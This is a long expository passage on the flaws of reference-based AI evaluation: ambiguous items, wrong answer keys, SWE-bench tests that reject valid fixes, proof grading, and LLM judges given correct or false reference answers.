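The system that asks for clarification serves users best but never gets the highest score. Adding the second figure to the key would give it full credit once the user replied, but the system that guesses would still score 100. Distinguishing the two systems requires a record of which reading each user had in mind and a way for the system to find out. FinInteract provides both, with a simulated user who answers yes-or-no questions from the hidden note.

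Being able to ask the user questions didn't help every model. GPT-5's accuracy on the intended reading rose from 6.4% to 20.2%, while GPT-4o's fell from 12.1% to 4.6%. When Wang and colleagues supplied the note, the two models reached 95.4% and 93.1%. Both could find the right figure once they knew the intended reading, but they were bad at getting that information from the user and using it.

Wang and colleagues also had five people read the questions and passages without the note and write the answer they would put in a key. They chose the default reading 66% of the time, so an ordinary benchmark would usually store that one. All five agreed on 93% of the items, and they reported noticing a second defensible answer less than 8% of the time. Agreement among annotators is weak evidence that a question has only one answer, because they may all have overlooked the same alternative.

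### Several hypotheses that fit the same observations

Sometimes the evidence in a question supports several answers, so no user can settle which is right. Suppose a rule turns 1 into 1, 10 into 1 and 100 into 1. The rule could be "reverse the digits", "divide the number by itself" or "always give 1". All three fit, but the first turns 12 into 21, while the others turn it into 1. This example comes from *GEAR* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a study of *abductive reasoning*, which means forming hypotheses to explain observations.

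He and colleagues gave nine models 1,500 problems from four benchmarks, each with one to four observations, and asked for hypotheses written as programs. The models produced 50,340 hypotheses, of which 17,835 fitted every observation given. He and colleagues then checked these against further observations from the same problem, much as a benchmark with a hidden test does. They report that scoring by a gold answer rejects about 80% of equally plausible hypotheses.

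A failed prediction is a good reason to reject a hypothesis, but the model didn't have the new observation when it answered. If the score is meant to measure how well a model reasons from the evidence it has, much of the difference between a pass and a fail here is luck. The 80% figure also needs some care, because it depends on how few observations the models saw and on treating every hypothesis that fits them as equally plausible, however contrived.

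Hidden tests also do not single out the gold hypothesis. On ACRE, a benchmark about which objects turn on a device, hypotheses that passed four hidden tests still gave an average of about 1.5 different predictions per input.

GEAR scores a set of hypotheses on three properties, without using a gold hypothesis. *Consistency* means fitting all the observations. *Generalizability* is the share of a fixed collection of inputs for which a hypothesis makes a prediction. *Diversity* is measured by the average number of different predictions per input and by the average dissimilarity between pairs of hypotheses. Suppose one hypothesis predicts 1, 2 and 3 for the inputs 0, 1 and 2, and another predicts 1, 2 and 2. Together they make four different input-prediction pairs across three inputs, so the first diversity measure is 4/3. They share two of the four pairs, so their dissimilarity is 1 − 2/4,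 or 1/2.

This method credits alternatives that no author thought of. But the hypotheses have to be precise enough to run, which is much harder to achieve in ordinary language. The score also measures diversity, not plausibility, so a strange hypothesis can raise it as much as an insightful one.

### Errors in the key

Audits keep finding wrong keys in well-known benchmarks. For *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) had experts check the 2,500 questions of Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very hard questions from many fields, with models' answers as additional evidence. The experts approved 668 items unchanged, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. Eight models scored 7 to 10 points higher on average on the revised benchmark, and 30 to 40 points higher on items whose question or answer had been wrong. Part of this gain may come from the method, because disagreements between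 models and the key helped guide the experts' checks.

Zhai and colleagues count ambiguous wording and missing conditions as errors in the question, and they revise such items until the answer is unique. That makes sense for an exam, but the revised benchmark can't measure how a system handles ambiguity. Experts still disagree on some of the uncertain items, and a new key for those would only hide the disagreement.

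*From Small to Large* (2026) audited the answer keys of 612 medical questions, distinguishing wrong keys from incomplete ones. Claude Opus 5.5 rated each key as correct, correct but with an equally defensible alternative, ambiguous, wrong or outdated. A second reviewer then tried to defend every flagged key, and 125 remained flagged. Removing those questions raised the accuracy of all twelve models by two to three points and changed their ranking only by separating two models that had been tied. On 94 questions, no model matched the key and at least eight gave the same other answer. The key remained flagged for 59 of these. Agreement among models on a different answer is a good reason to check the key, but over a third of the keys in this group held up.

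Statistical methods can find suspicious items with less effort. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, report that 81% of the items their method flagged were mislabelled or subjective, compared with 3% of the others. Mislabelled and subjective items need different remedies, so someone still has to read the flagged items to decide what to do with them.

### Where a fixed key works

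A fixed key works well when all the acceptable responses are forms of one answer. Scoring is then inexpensive, repeatable and transparent, since anyone can trace a verdict back to an entry in the key. A small classifier or a matching model recognises more of those forms but is less transparent.

Authors can also write questions so that this condition holds. In FrontierMath, a benchmark of research-level and other very hard mathematics problems, a system submits a short program that returns its answer, often a whole number, so there is little room for differences in wording. The benchmark still contained mistakes. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, an update in June 2026 addressed errors in 42% of the problems, correcting 135 and removing 12. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* reports that the error in one public problem was in the question, and that several models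 had correctly solved the problem as written. Because the problem was meant to have one answer, correcting the statement was enough to repair it.

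## Code and proofs with more than one correct solution

Two programs can do the same job with entirely different code, and two proofs of the same theorem can use different ideas. No answer key could list every correct program or proof, so benchmarks for code usually run the candidate program and check what it does. This works well unless the checks are based on one particular solution, in which case the benchmark still relies on a reference answer, but in a way that is harder to notice.

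### What a test checks

Suppose a task asks for a function that returns the largest number in a list. One candidate sorts the list and takes the last element. Another goes through the list and keeps the largest number so far. Both pass a test that supplies 3, 9 and 4 and expects 9, although either would get a low BLEU score with the other as the reference. The test also uses a stored answer, but this input has only one correct output.

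Whoever writes a test also has to choose how to call the function and which results to check. If the task leaves those choices open, a correct program based on different choices can fail the test.

SWE-bench, a coding benchmark from 2023, uses tests to evaluate fixes on a large scale. Its tasks come from real repairs in 12 open-source Python projects. In each case, a user had reported an issue and a developer had responded with a pull request containing a fix and tests for it. The system being evaluated receives the user's report and the code from before the fix, but not the tests. Some tests fail on the old code and should pass once the issue is fixed, while others check that existing functions still work. A proposed fix succeeds only if it passes all of them.

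The developer wrote those tests to check one fix, often after a discussion that is not shown to the system. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes an issue in which a user reports that a function ignores its "copy" argument. The test passes only if the function issues a warning that exactly matches the wording the developers settled on during their discussion.

OpenAI had 93 software developers screen 1,699 tasks, with three developers reviewing each task. They flagged 61.1% for tests that might reject valid solutions and 38.3% for vague descriptions. One developer's objection was enough to flag a task, so these figures are probably overestimates. The 500 tasks that OpenAI kept became SWE-bench Verified. GPT-4o solved 33.2% of them, compared with 16% of the original SWE-bench. The new set contained a larger share of easy tasks, but success rates also rose among tasks of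 similar difficulty, as one would expect if many of the discarded tasks had been nearly impossible.

### The 2026 audit of SWE-bench Verified

Even this filter missed many flawed tasks. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of the 138 tasks, out of 500, that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every problem they flagged. They found material flaws in 59.4% of the audited tasks.

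| Main flaw | Share of the 138 tasks | Number of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow tests, which require details of one implementation | 35.5% | 49 |
| Wide tests, which check functions the task did not ask for | 18.8% | 26 |
| Other flaws | 5.1% | 7 |
| Total | 59.4% | 82 |

The task pylint-4551 shows how a *narrow test* works. It concerns pyreverse, which draws diagrams of a program's classes. A user complains that pyreverse ignores type hints, the notes in Python code that specify what kind of value a variable holds, and asks for the diagrams to show them. The developer who fixed this put part of the work in a new function called `get_annotation`, and the test file begins by importing that function by name. The name appears nowhere in the task. If a candidate solves the problem without a function of that name, Python stops with an import error before running any of the tests in the file, even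 if the candidate's diagrams are correct.

The tests in sympy-18199 are *wide*. One pull request fixed three separate issues in a function that finds roots in modular arithmetic. The task describes only one of them, a missing root at zero, but the tests cover all three. Models often fixed that issue and failed the tests for the other two. To repair a narrow test, the author should check the diagram instead of the function's name, or mention the name in the task. To repair a wide test, the author should drop the extra checks or ask for the extra work in the task.

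The 59.4% figure covers only tasks that OpenAI chose because o3 often failed them. Tests that reject correct solutions are one cause of such failures, so the figure is not an estimate for the whole benchmark. If the other 362 tasks were all sound, 82 of the 500 tasks, or about 16%, would be flawed. The true share may well be higher, because o3 can consistently pass a narrow test if it happens to write the kind of solution the test accepts. Another model with a different but equally good solution would fail the same task.

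Flaws in even 16% of tasks matter when comparing the highest-scoring systems. A system that solved every sound task and none of the flawed ones would score about 84%, and the best published score at the time of the audit was 80.9%.

### How memory of the fix helps

GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had identified as almost impossible. In one of them, django-14725, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description does not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that the parameter was introduced around version 4.1 of the web framework Django, so it had evidently learned about the change in training. OpenAI also got GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash to reproduce original fixes or details of task descriptions, sometimes word for word.

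Memorised solutions inflate scores on any benchmark, but they help even more when narrow tests require arbitrary details that programming skill can't supply. Suppose two models each write an acceptable fix for 90 of 100 issues, and 30 of those fixes face a test that requires an unmentioned name. If one model has memorised 20 of the names and the other none, they score 80 and 60. Their recognition rates, meaning the share of acceptable fixes that pass, are 89% and 67%, and the whole gap comes from memory. If the higher-scoring model were also the newer one, readers could easily mistake that gap for progress.

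OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark built in a similar way, but withdrew that recommendation later in 2026. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks. A review by AI agents and a researcher judged 200 of them broken, and a separate review by human engineers judged 249 broken. These are 27% and 34% of all the public tasks, so the resulting estimate of about 30% describes the whole benchmark, unlike the estimate from the earlier audit. According to OpenAI, the problem arises because developers write the tests in a pull request to validate a specific change, not to define what any solution must do.

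Many tests are already too lenient, so relaxing them would not solve the problem. *SWE-ABS* (2026) strengthened the test suites of SWE-bench Verified and reran 11,041 patches (code changes) that the original tests had accepted. The new tests rejected 19.78% of them, and the top system's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, moving it from first place to fifth. In one Django task, a fix has to convert a password to text before passing it on, but the original test used only passwords that were already text, so 25 wrong patches passed. An independent audit of 100 random tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, found that lenient tests were the most common fault. A single suite can therefore have both a low recognition rate and a high false acceptance rate, for example if it requires a specific function name but never checks an important case. Added tests can also introduce new narrow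 requirements unless someone tries them on different kinds of correct solutions.

### A judge that sees the original fix

A language model could read the code as well as run it, and so recognise a valid solution that the tests reject. If the model also sees the original fix, it may rely on it too heavily. *SWE-Cycle* (Guan, Fu and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence that showing the fix does no harm. Its judge, based on Claude Opus 4.5, gives each submission up to two points for the code itself and up to two for how it runs. The judge scored the same submissions with and without access to the original fix, and the paper compares both sets of verdicts with those of an ordinary test script.

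| | With the original fix | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Code changes wrongly rejected | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| Code changes wrongly accepted | 8.7% | 14.3% |
| Generated tests wrongly rejected | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Generated tests wrongly accepted | 35.2% | 34.9% |

(In the last two rows, the system's task was to write tests for a bug.) Guan and colleagues conclude that the reference makes the judge more precise without making it more rigid. The result is weaker than it looks, because "wrongly" here means "in disagreement with the script". If the script and the judge both reject a valid solution, the comparison counts the judge as right. The table therefore never counts rejecting such a solution as wrongful, even though valid solutions that the script rejects are the ones at issue.

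Accepting a correct solution can be counted as a wrongful acceptance. Suppose a candidate fixes an issue in an unusual way and the script fails it. A judge without the original fix accepts the candidate, while a judge with the fix rejects it for looking different. The table would then record an error for the first judge and a correct verdict for the second. Some of the drop from 14.3% to 8.7% could therefore come from the rigidity that the experiment was meant to detect. It could also come from real precision, and these numbers are not enough to distinguish the two.

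The scoring rule also makes wrongful rejections unlikely. Guan and colleagues set the pass threshold at two of the four points. A code change that the script accepts has passed the tests, so it should earn both points for running correctly. Those two points bring it to the threshold however harshly the judge reviews the code, so a valid solution could lose a point for an unfamiliar approach and still pass.

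*SWE-Cycle* itself gives good reason to distrust the script. People examined 371 cases in which the script disagreed with the judge that had the original fix, and they agreed with the judge in 98.6% of them. Guan and colleagues attribute 36% of all disagreements to the script being too strict, which includes giving no credit for partial fixes as well as for complete alternatives. In one case, a system defined two constants and used them throughout the code, where the original fix had repeated the text in several files. All 13 target tests passed, but the script gave no credit because the system had changed a different set of files.

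These human verdicts support the judge more strongly than the script's verdicts do. But they are not fully independent of the judge, because the annotators studied the original fix to establish the correct approach and read the judge's reasoning before deciding. If seeing the original fix makes a model accept fewer solutions as correct, it could do the same to a person.

Guan and colleagues also infer that giving the judge the original fix did not lower the scores of good solutions, because the submissions that scored highest with the fix scored no higher without it. But a good solution that had lost points would no longer be in the highest-scoring group. It would be among the submissions with middling scores, which did score higher without the fix, by up to 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 1.

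Showing the judge the original fix can also help an alternative solution. In django-16877, the judge with the fix rated a candidate as equivalent and gave it full marks. Without the fix, the judge gave it one point out of four because of leftover text from a file merge, which did not affect the program. In a fair test of the overall effect, engineers who had not seen the original fix would collect valid solutions that differ from it, and the judge would score those solutions with and without the fix.

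### Grading proofs with and without a solution

A theorem, like a programming task, can have many correct solutions, but a proof usually can't be tested by running it. Proofs in a formal language such as Lean are an exception, because a program checks that every step follows from the rules of logic. The checker accepts any valid proof without comparing it to a reference proof, so only the formal statement of the theorem has to be right. Proofs in ordinary language need a grader, who often has an official solution and a *marking scheme*, a list of steps and faults with points attached.

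*Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2025) measured what these materials contribute. Experts graded 435 model-written proofs of 145 competition problems on the usual 0-to-7 scale. For each problem, they had a marking scheme that a model had drafted from reference solutions, but they were told to treat it as a guide and give credit for valid alternatives. Several models then graded the same proofs. The table shows how many points, on average, the models' grades were from the experts'.

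| Model grading the proofs | Scheme and solution | Scheme only | Solution only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 0.96 | 1.07 | 1.33 | 1.68 |
| GPT-5 | 1.06 | 1.02 | 1.40 | 1.71 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.34 | 1.14 | 1.91 | 2.11 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.36 | 1.30 | 2.74 | 2.84 |

The marking scheme helped much more than the solution did, and for every model but o3, adding the solution to the scheme made the grades slightly worse. The scheme helped partly because the experts had used the same one. When Ma and colleagues gave o3 a newly generated scheme for each problem, its grades moved further from the experts'. A model can see from the experts' scheme how these graders divide up the seven points, which helps it match their grades but doesn't necessarily make it better at judging the mathematics.

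With the scheme and solution, o3 gave high-quality proofs (5 to 7 points) an average of 0.8 points more than it did without these materials. Without them, it was too generous to poor proofs (0 to 2 points) by 1.7 points. The first result suggests that reference materials don't generally make a grader mark good proofs down, but the average could easily hide a penalty on the few that took another route.

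### Valid proofs by another route

Prompts for model graders now often address this problem directly. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), which presents the evaluation platform MathArena, instructs its grader to match the steps of a different valid method to the steps in the grading scheme that play the same logical role, and not to deduct points just because a step from the scheme is missing. A prompt in *QED-Nano* (2026) describes the reference solution as "an anchor for sufficiency, not exclusivity", meaning that it shows what is enough for full marks, but other proofs may be enough too. A prompt in *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (2025) allows other reasoning but, where a problem has a final answer, accepts only the one in the reference.

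More capable models seem better able to follow such an instruction. Ma and colleagues compared a flexible instruction with a strict one that penalised any departure from the scheme. o3 had a lower average error with the flexible instruction (0.96 points against 1.10), while Gemini 2.5 Pro (1.23 against 1.34) and o4-mini (1.27 against 1.37) had lower errors with the strict one. Ma and colleagues suggest that weaker models give too much credit unless the instructions are strict.

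But the strict instruction made all three models worse at ranking proofs of the same problem. It helped the weaker models only by lowering their grades, which had been too high. Gemini's grades were 0.63 points too high on average with the flexible instruction and 0.32 with the strict one. An evaluator could get a similar benefit by subtracting a constant from the grades, without telling the model to penalize proofs that use other methods.

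*When LLMs Help* (Mahinpei, Druchyna and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) provides some direct evidence of such punishment. In the study, OpenAI's small o3-mini model graded 30 students' answers to a five-part proof question from a university course, using the grading criteria and the instructor's solution. It sometimes gave a lower grade because the student's approach differed greatly from the instructor's. Two human teaching assistants chose the same grade for the quality of the solution 86.7% of the time, while o3-mini agreed with the graduate assistant 67.3% of the time. Different approaches are only one reason for the lower agreement, since o3-mini also penalized small errors more heavily and required steps that the course let students skip. The study covers one question and one weak model, so it shows that the problem occurs but not how common it is.

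Human graders can also reject valid proofs because of rules unrelated to a reference. *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025) showed its judges a correct solution alongside each problem, and their instructions concern rigour rather than method. But under one rule, judges mark a proof as incorrect if it cites a theorem too obscure to find quickly online, even if the theorem is true and the proof valid.

A newer benchmark gives little evidence about grading alternative proofs because every proof in it follows the official solution. Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, inserted errors into the official solutions to six olympiad problems to make 48 flawed proofs. They measured agreement with human grades by a version of kappa, which has the same scale as Scott's π but penalises large differences more than small ones. Two human experts reached 0.76. No model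 exceeded 0.53 without the official solution and marking scheme. Providing them raised model scores by 0.06 on average, but all stayed below 0.70. A grader with the official solution can find the errors by comparing the two texts line by line, but that method would work poorly on a proof that starts from a different idea.

### Partial credit on an unfamiliar route

A complete proof that takes a different approach from the reference is easier to grade than an unfinished one, because the grader only has to check that each step is valid. If the proof is unfinished, the grader also has to estimate how far along it is, which requires knowing how the approach would continue.

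A marking scheme based on one solution gives little help in grading a different one. Experts who reviewed the schemes in the study by Ma and colleagues noticed that the points usually followed the steps of the official solution. For one olympiad problem, the model-written scheme divided the points among those steps, while the competition's own scheme awarded them according to the strength of the bound the student proved. A student who proved a fairly strong bound by an unexpected method would earn points under the competition's scheme but might get none under the model-written one. Schemes that reward intermediate results can therefore give credit for unanticipated methods, at least when partial results have a natural order.

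*RefGrader* (Mahdavi, Mahdavinia and colleagues, 2025) instead collects many solutions to each problem from an online forum. A model groups them by approach and picks the group closest to the candidate solution. It then identifies the main steps of that approach, divides seven points among them and grades the candidate solution against this rubric. The principle is the same as scoring a translation against its best-matching reference, but the references here differ in ideas as well as wording.

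Mahdavi and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro graded proofs badly without reference solutions. On proofs from MathArena, it came within one point of the human grade only 32% of the time, while always guessing the most common grade would have done so 56% of the time. It was especially generous to weak and incomplete proofs. They report that their full procedure agreed better with human graders, but it still depends on somebody having posted a solution that takes a similar approach. The procedure compares a new approach with the nearest known one, so it may check for steps that the new proof does not need.

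## Language-model judges that are shown a reference

An evaluator can give a language model the question, a reference answer and a candidate answer, and ask for a verdict. Comparing code with the original fix, or a proof with the official solution, is one case of this method. Unlike a text metric or a test suite, the judge can in principle recognise a good answer that looks nothing like the reference. References make judges much more accurate on questions with a single answer. The evidence is weaker for tasks with many good answers, and in one recent experiment a reference did serious harm.

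### What goes into the prompt

The prompt usually contains instructions, the user's question, the reference, the candidate and a format for the verdict. In the *pointwise* form, the judge gives one candidate a score or a verdict such as "correct". In the *pairwise* form, it picks the better of two candidates.

Pairwise verdicts can depend on which candidate comes first, so evaluators often run each pair in both orders. When the two verdicts conflict, *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) counts the pair as a tie, whereas *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) averages the judge's accuracy over the two orders. If a judge always picked the first candidate, every pair would be a tie under the first rule, and averaging would give the judge an accuracy of 50%.

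Instructions for using the reference vary more. Some prompts include it with little guidance. The prompt in *No Free Labels* states that the reference "is always correct" and has the judge begin by comparing the candidate with it. Shi and colleagues wrote two prompts, *RefEval* and *RefMatch*. *RefEval* presents the reference as an example of a successful response. The judge chooses the candidate that better follows the user's instruction, using the reference to check facts and to see how closely each candidate matches it. With *RefMatch*, the judge chooses based only on which candidate is more similar to the reference. BERTScore makes the same comparison using embeddings instead of a judge that reads the texts.

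### When the judge can't answer the question

The main argument for references is that checking an answer against a correct one is easier than working out the correct one. A judge without a reference has to do both. Krumdick and colleagues compare such a judge to a student who grades an exam they couldn't have passed, without an answer key.

References written by another model aren't always reliable. MT-Bench, a widely used set of conversational questions, came with references written by GPT-4 for its mathematics and reasoning questions. Krumdick and colleagues found that 15 of these 40 references were wrong or inconsistent. One gave the area of the triangle with corners at (0, 0), (−1, 1) and (3, 3) as 0 instead of 3, so a judge that relied on it would mark every correct answer wrong.

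The researchers corrected the 40 references by hand and added 160 new questions on business and finance, with answers written by experts. Six models answered all 200 questions. Three analysts with finance degrees graded each of the 1,200 responses, and the researchers dropped the 13% without a clear verdict. Five of the six models then judged the remaining responses with no reference, with their own answer as the reference, or with the human-written one.

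The study measures agreement between judge and analysts by Cohen's kappa:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of verdicts on which they agree and pₑ is the share expected by chance. If they agree on 85% of verdicts and would agree on 50% by chance, κ is 0.7. The table gives κ for pairwise judging by the two strongest judges, split by whether the judge had answered the question correctly itself.

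| Judge | Its own answer | No reference | Own answer as reference | Human-written reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Right | 0.51 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| GPT-4o | Wrong | 0.28 | 0.14 | 0.80 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Right | 0.48 | 0.74 | 0.91 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Wrong | 0.27 | 0.19 | 0.80 |

Without a reference, both judges agreed with the analysts much less on questions the judges had got wrong than on those they had got right. Using a judge's own answer as the reference helped only when that answer was right. GPT-4o's overall kappa obscures this because it had answered most questions correctly, so using its own answers raised the figure from 0.47 to 0.64. With the human-written reference, the judges agreed with the analysts almost as much on questions they had got wrong as on those they had got right. Such a reference therefore matters most on hard questions and for judges weaker than the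 systems they grade.

These references are useful because they are correct, whoever wrote them. On questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, kappa was 0.69 with the human-written references and 0.61 with GPT-4o's answers, a difference that was not statistically significant. Kappa was 0.46 with no reference and 0.21 with deliberately wrong ones. An evaluator can therefore save work by having people check model-written references instead of writing new ones, but an unchecked reference may be worse than no reference.

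A good reference can also make up for a weaker judge, though not always. In pointwise judging, the small Qwen 2.5 7B reached a kappa of 0.63 with human-written references, while GPT-4o reached 0.52 with references it wrote itself. In pairwise judging, GPT-4o did better, with a kappa of 0.64 to Qwen's 0.56.

Even with a reference, the result still depends heavily on the judge. When Krumdick and colleagues picked whichever candidate was more similar to the human-written reference, kappa was 0.02 using BLEU, 0.26 using ROUGE and 0.38 using the best embedding model. With the same references, kappa was 0.50 for the weakest LLM judge and 0.87 for the strongest.

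These results are weakened by the fact that the analysts, like the judge, graded against the human-written references. Under their guidelines, they had to treat a reference as correct even if they found a mistake in it, and mark a response incorrect if it reached the right answer but its intermediate steps disagreed with the reference. A judge shown the same reference therefore agrees with the analysts more often partly because it has the same evidence. As in the *SWE-Cycle* comparison, if both reject a valid solution because it departs from the reference, their agreement counts as a success for the judge.

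Krumdick and colleagues wrote questions with one unambiguous answer and left out MT-Bench's open-ended tasks, such as writing a travel blog post about Hawaii. Their results are strong evidence for giving judges a reference on such unambiguous questions, but very little evidence about open-ended tasks.

### References for open-ended requests

Shi and colleagues tested references on a wider range of requests, including multi-turn conversations and summaries written to a user's instructions. They used five datasets in which people had chosen the better of two responses. GPT-4o wrote the references, and 11 less capable open models judged the pairs. A judge's accuracy is the share of pairs on which it chose the same response as the people.

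| Prompt | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Basic prompt, no reference | 72.3% |
| The authors' own prompt, no reference | 73.7% |
| Two simpler prompts with a reference | 74.0% and 74.8% |
| RefMatch | 77.7% |
| RefEval | 79.1% |

Adding a reference without much guidance helped only a little. Shi and colleagues report that RefEval beat the basic prompt by 6.8 points. Its 5.4-point lead over their own reference-free prompt is a better estimate of what the reference adds, because that prompt also asks the judge to consider factual accuracy and length. In the pointwise form, the gain over a basic prompt was similar, from 67.8% to 73.6%.

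References improved accuracy most for weak judges. Mistral 7B rose from 61.2% to 69.6%, while Llama 3.1 70B rose from 85.6% to 85.9% and Qwen 2.5 14B fell from 83.3% to 82.4%. Much of the benefit probably comes from the knowledge a stronger model puts into the reference. When GPT-4o judged with references it had written itself, its accuracy was 87.6%, compared with 86.8% to 86.9% for the best prompts without a reference.

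Better references can help strong judges as well. On a set of deliberately difficult pairs, GPT-4o was right 85.4% of the time without a reference, 86.8% with its own references and 88.4% with those references after people edited them. Poor references help much less. References from the 7-billion-parameter Tulu 2 raised Llama 3.1 70B's average over four datasets by 0.2 points, while references from GPT-4o raised it by 2.4.

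Using several references raised accuracy only slightly, from 78.2% to 78.9% on four datasets. Shi and colleagues had the judge compare each pair several times, each time with a reference from a different leading model, and took a majority vote. Like averaging over paraphrased references, a majority vote can penalise a response that resembles one reference but not the others.

### What the accuracy measures

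An accuracy of 79.1% means that the judge agreed with the one recorded human preference in 79.1% of pairs. If both responses in a pair were good and people could reasonably prefer either, the judge still gets no credit for choosing the one the human didn't choose, because the measure can't record that both were acceptable.

RefEval makes a similar assumption when it instructs the judge to discourage content that goes beyond the reference. Suppose a user asks how to lower a heating bill, and the reference suggests sealing the windows and turning down the thermostat. Under this instruction, the judge would mark down a candidate for also mentioning a free home energy inspection, however useful that addition is.

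The assumption of one best answer can thus affect both the judge's instruction and the labelled pairs used to measure its accuracy, and these effects could reinforce each other. If the people who labelled the pairs tended to prefer short, conventional responses, an instruction to penalise extra content would raise accuracy without making the judge any better at recognising an unusual good answer. We couldn't tell this apart from real improvement by looking at the average accuracy.

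The results for RefMatch give some indirect evidence. The 11 weaker judges predicted human preferences more accurately when they went by similarity to GPT-4o's response (77.7%) than when they relied on their own judgment (73.7%). GPT-4o as the judge was less accurate with RefMatch (84.6%) than with the reference-free prompt (86.8%). A capable judge evidently becomes less accurate when it considers only similarity, presumably because people sometimes prefer the response that is less like the reference.

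References also made the judges agree with each other more often, on 81.4% of pairs instead of 76.6%. Shi and colleagues treat this as a sign of less arbitrary judgment, and it may be one. But a shared reference could also raise agreement by leading the judges to the same mistakes.

### Training with a reference-guided judge

Shi and colleagues then used the judges for training. They started with two small models, Llama 3 8B and a version of Qwen 2.5 7B, and 60,000 user requests. DeepSeek-V3 wrote a reference for every request, for about $40 in total. The models first learned to imitate these references. Next, each model wrote five answers to a request and judged all ten pairs itself, with the reference in its prompt. A training method called direct preference optimization then made the best of the five answers more likely and the worst less likely.

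The table compares this method with alternatives for the second stage. Both benchmarks measure how a model's answers fare against GPT-4's.

| Training | Llama, AlpacaEval | Llama, Arena-Hard | Qwen, AlpacaEval | Qwen, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 53.9 | 42.2 | 48.8 | 56.5 |
| Then BERTScore against the reference | 58.8 | 53.0 | 55.3 | 64.5 |
| Then self-judging without a reference | 67.5 | 53.8 | 65.1 | 71.8 |
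| Then self-judging with RefEval | 73.1 | 58.7 | 70.0 | 74.1 |
| Then a separate reward model | 73.9 | 58.6 | 66.8 | 72.2 |

Most of the improvement over imitation came from self-judging, which works fairly well without a reference. The reference added another 2.3 to 5.6 points, enough to match ArmoRM, a reward model which needed preference data for training. The reference helped both models substantially on coding and mathematics, but it helped Qwen less on creative tasks. This is the expected pattern if references are most useful where there are fewer good answers.

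Both benchmarks also use language models as judges, a 2023 version of GPT-4 for AlpacaEval and GPT-4o for Arena-Hard. The scores measure how often those two judges prefer the trained model's answers, not how often users would. Neither benchmark measures variety, so the scores could rise even if this training, like training with BLEU, led the model to produce fewer kinds of good answer.

### Judges that ignore the reference

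A judge that is shown a reference may not use it. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, tested this by replacing correct references with false ones. In one example, the question is who Mowgli's main enemy is in *The Jungle Book*, and the reference "Shere Khan" is replaced with "Bing Russell". A judge that applies the reference should accept "Bing Russell" and reject "Shere Khan".

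Lee and colleagues tested 13 judges on four sets of factual questions, replacing the correct reference with a false one. The false reference was either the answer to some other question (a *random swap*) or a believable wrong answer (a *plausible swap*). They counted a judgment as accurate if it followed the reference in the prompt, even when that reference was false. On SciQ, a set of science questions, random swaps lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from 98.5% to 49.8% and GPT-5's only from 97.6% to 95.3%.

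GPT-4o's 49.8% is an average of two very different results. The next table gives the share of answers each judge credited after a random swap on SciQ.

| Judge | Answers that match the false reference | Answers that match the original reference |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.0% | 14.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 47.1% | 76.9% |
| Qwen3 4B, reasoning version | 92.7% | 76.0% |
| Qwen3 30B, reasoning version | 94.4% | 25.4% |
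| GPT-5 | 98.8% | 8.2% |

If the supplied reference defines which answers are acceptable, the first column is the recognition rate h and the second is the false acceptance rate f. GPT-4o rejected almost every answer, as if an answer had to agree with both the reference and the model's own knowledge. The small Qwen3 model accepted almost every answer, as if agreement with either was enough. For Qwen 2.5 72B, h was lower than f, so a system that agreed with the reference more often would, on average, have received a lower score.

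The problem seems to arise when the reference contradicts the answer the judge would give on its own. When Lee and colleagues used a false reference that matched the judge's own wrong answer, accuracy was nearly the same as with the correct one. False references about famous people lowered accuracy more than those about obscure people, and false references about quickly changing facts lowered it less than those about facts that never change. The last result makes the problem less serious in practice, since a judge's knowledge of quickly changing facts is the most likely to be out of date.

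When Lee and colleagues told GPT-4o to base its verdict solely on the reference, the drop on SciQ shrank only from 48.7 to 34.1 points. Asking it to reason step by step increased the drop to 66.2 points, because the model could then identify the reference as false. But step-by-step reasoning reduced the drop when the swaps were plausible.

Lee and colleagues call this a fundamental limitation of LLM judges. Their finding that larger models are no better supports that claim, but their comparison of model types doesn't. On SciQ, Qwen3 30B scored 49.3% after random swaps, while its reasoning version scored 85.2%. GPT-5, the newest judge in the study, lost at most 2.8 points on any of the four datasets. The problem seems to be serious in the judges from 2024 and much smaller in at least one model from 2025.

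Whether ignoring the reference is a mistake depends on whether the reference or the judge's training is right. Suppose the reference names the winner of last week's election and the judge's training data predates the election. If the judge relies on its training, it rejects correct answers, which lowers h, and may accept outdated ones, which raises f. But if the reference is wrong, like the one that gives the triangle an area of 0, relying on training can lead the judge to accept correct answers and reject wrong ones, so h rises and f falls.

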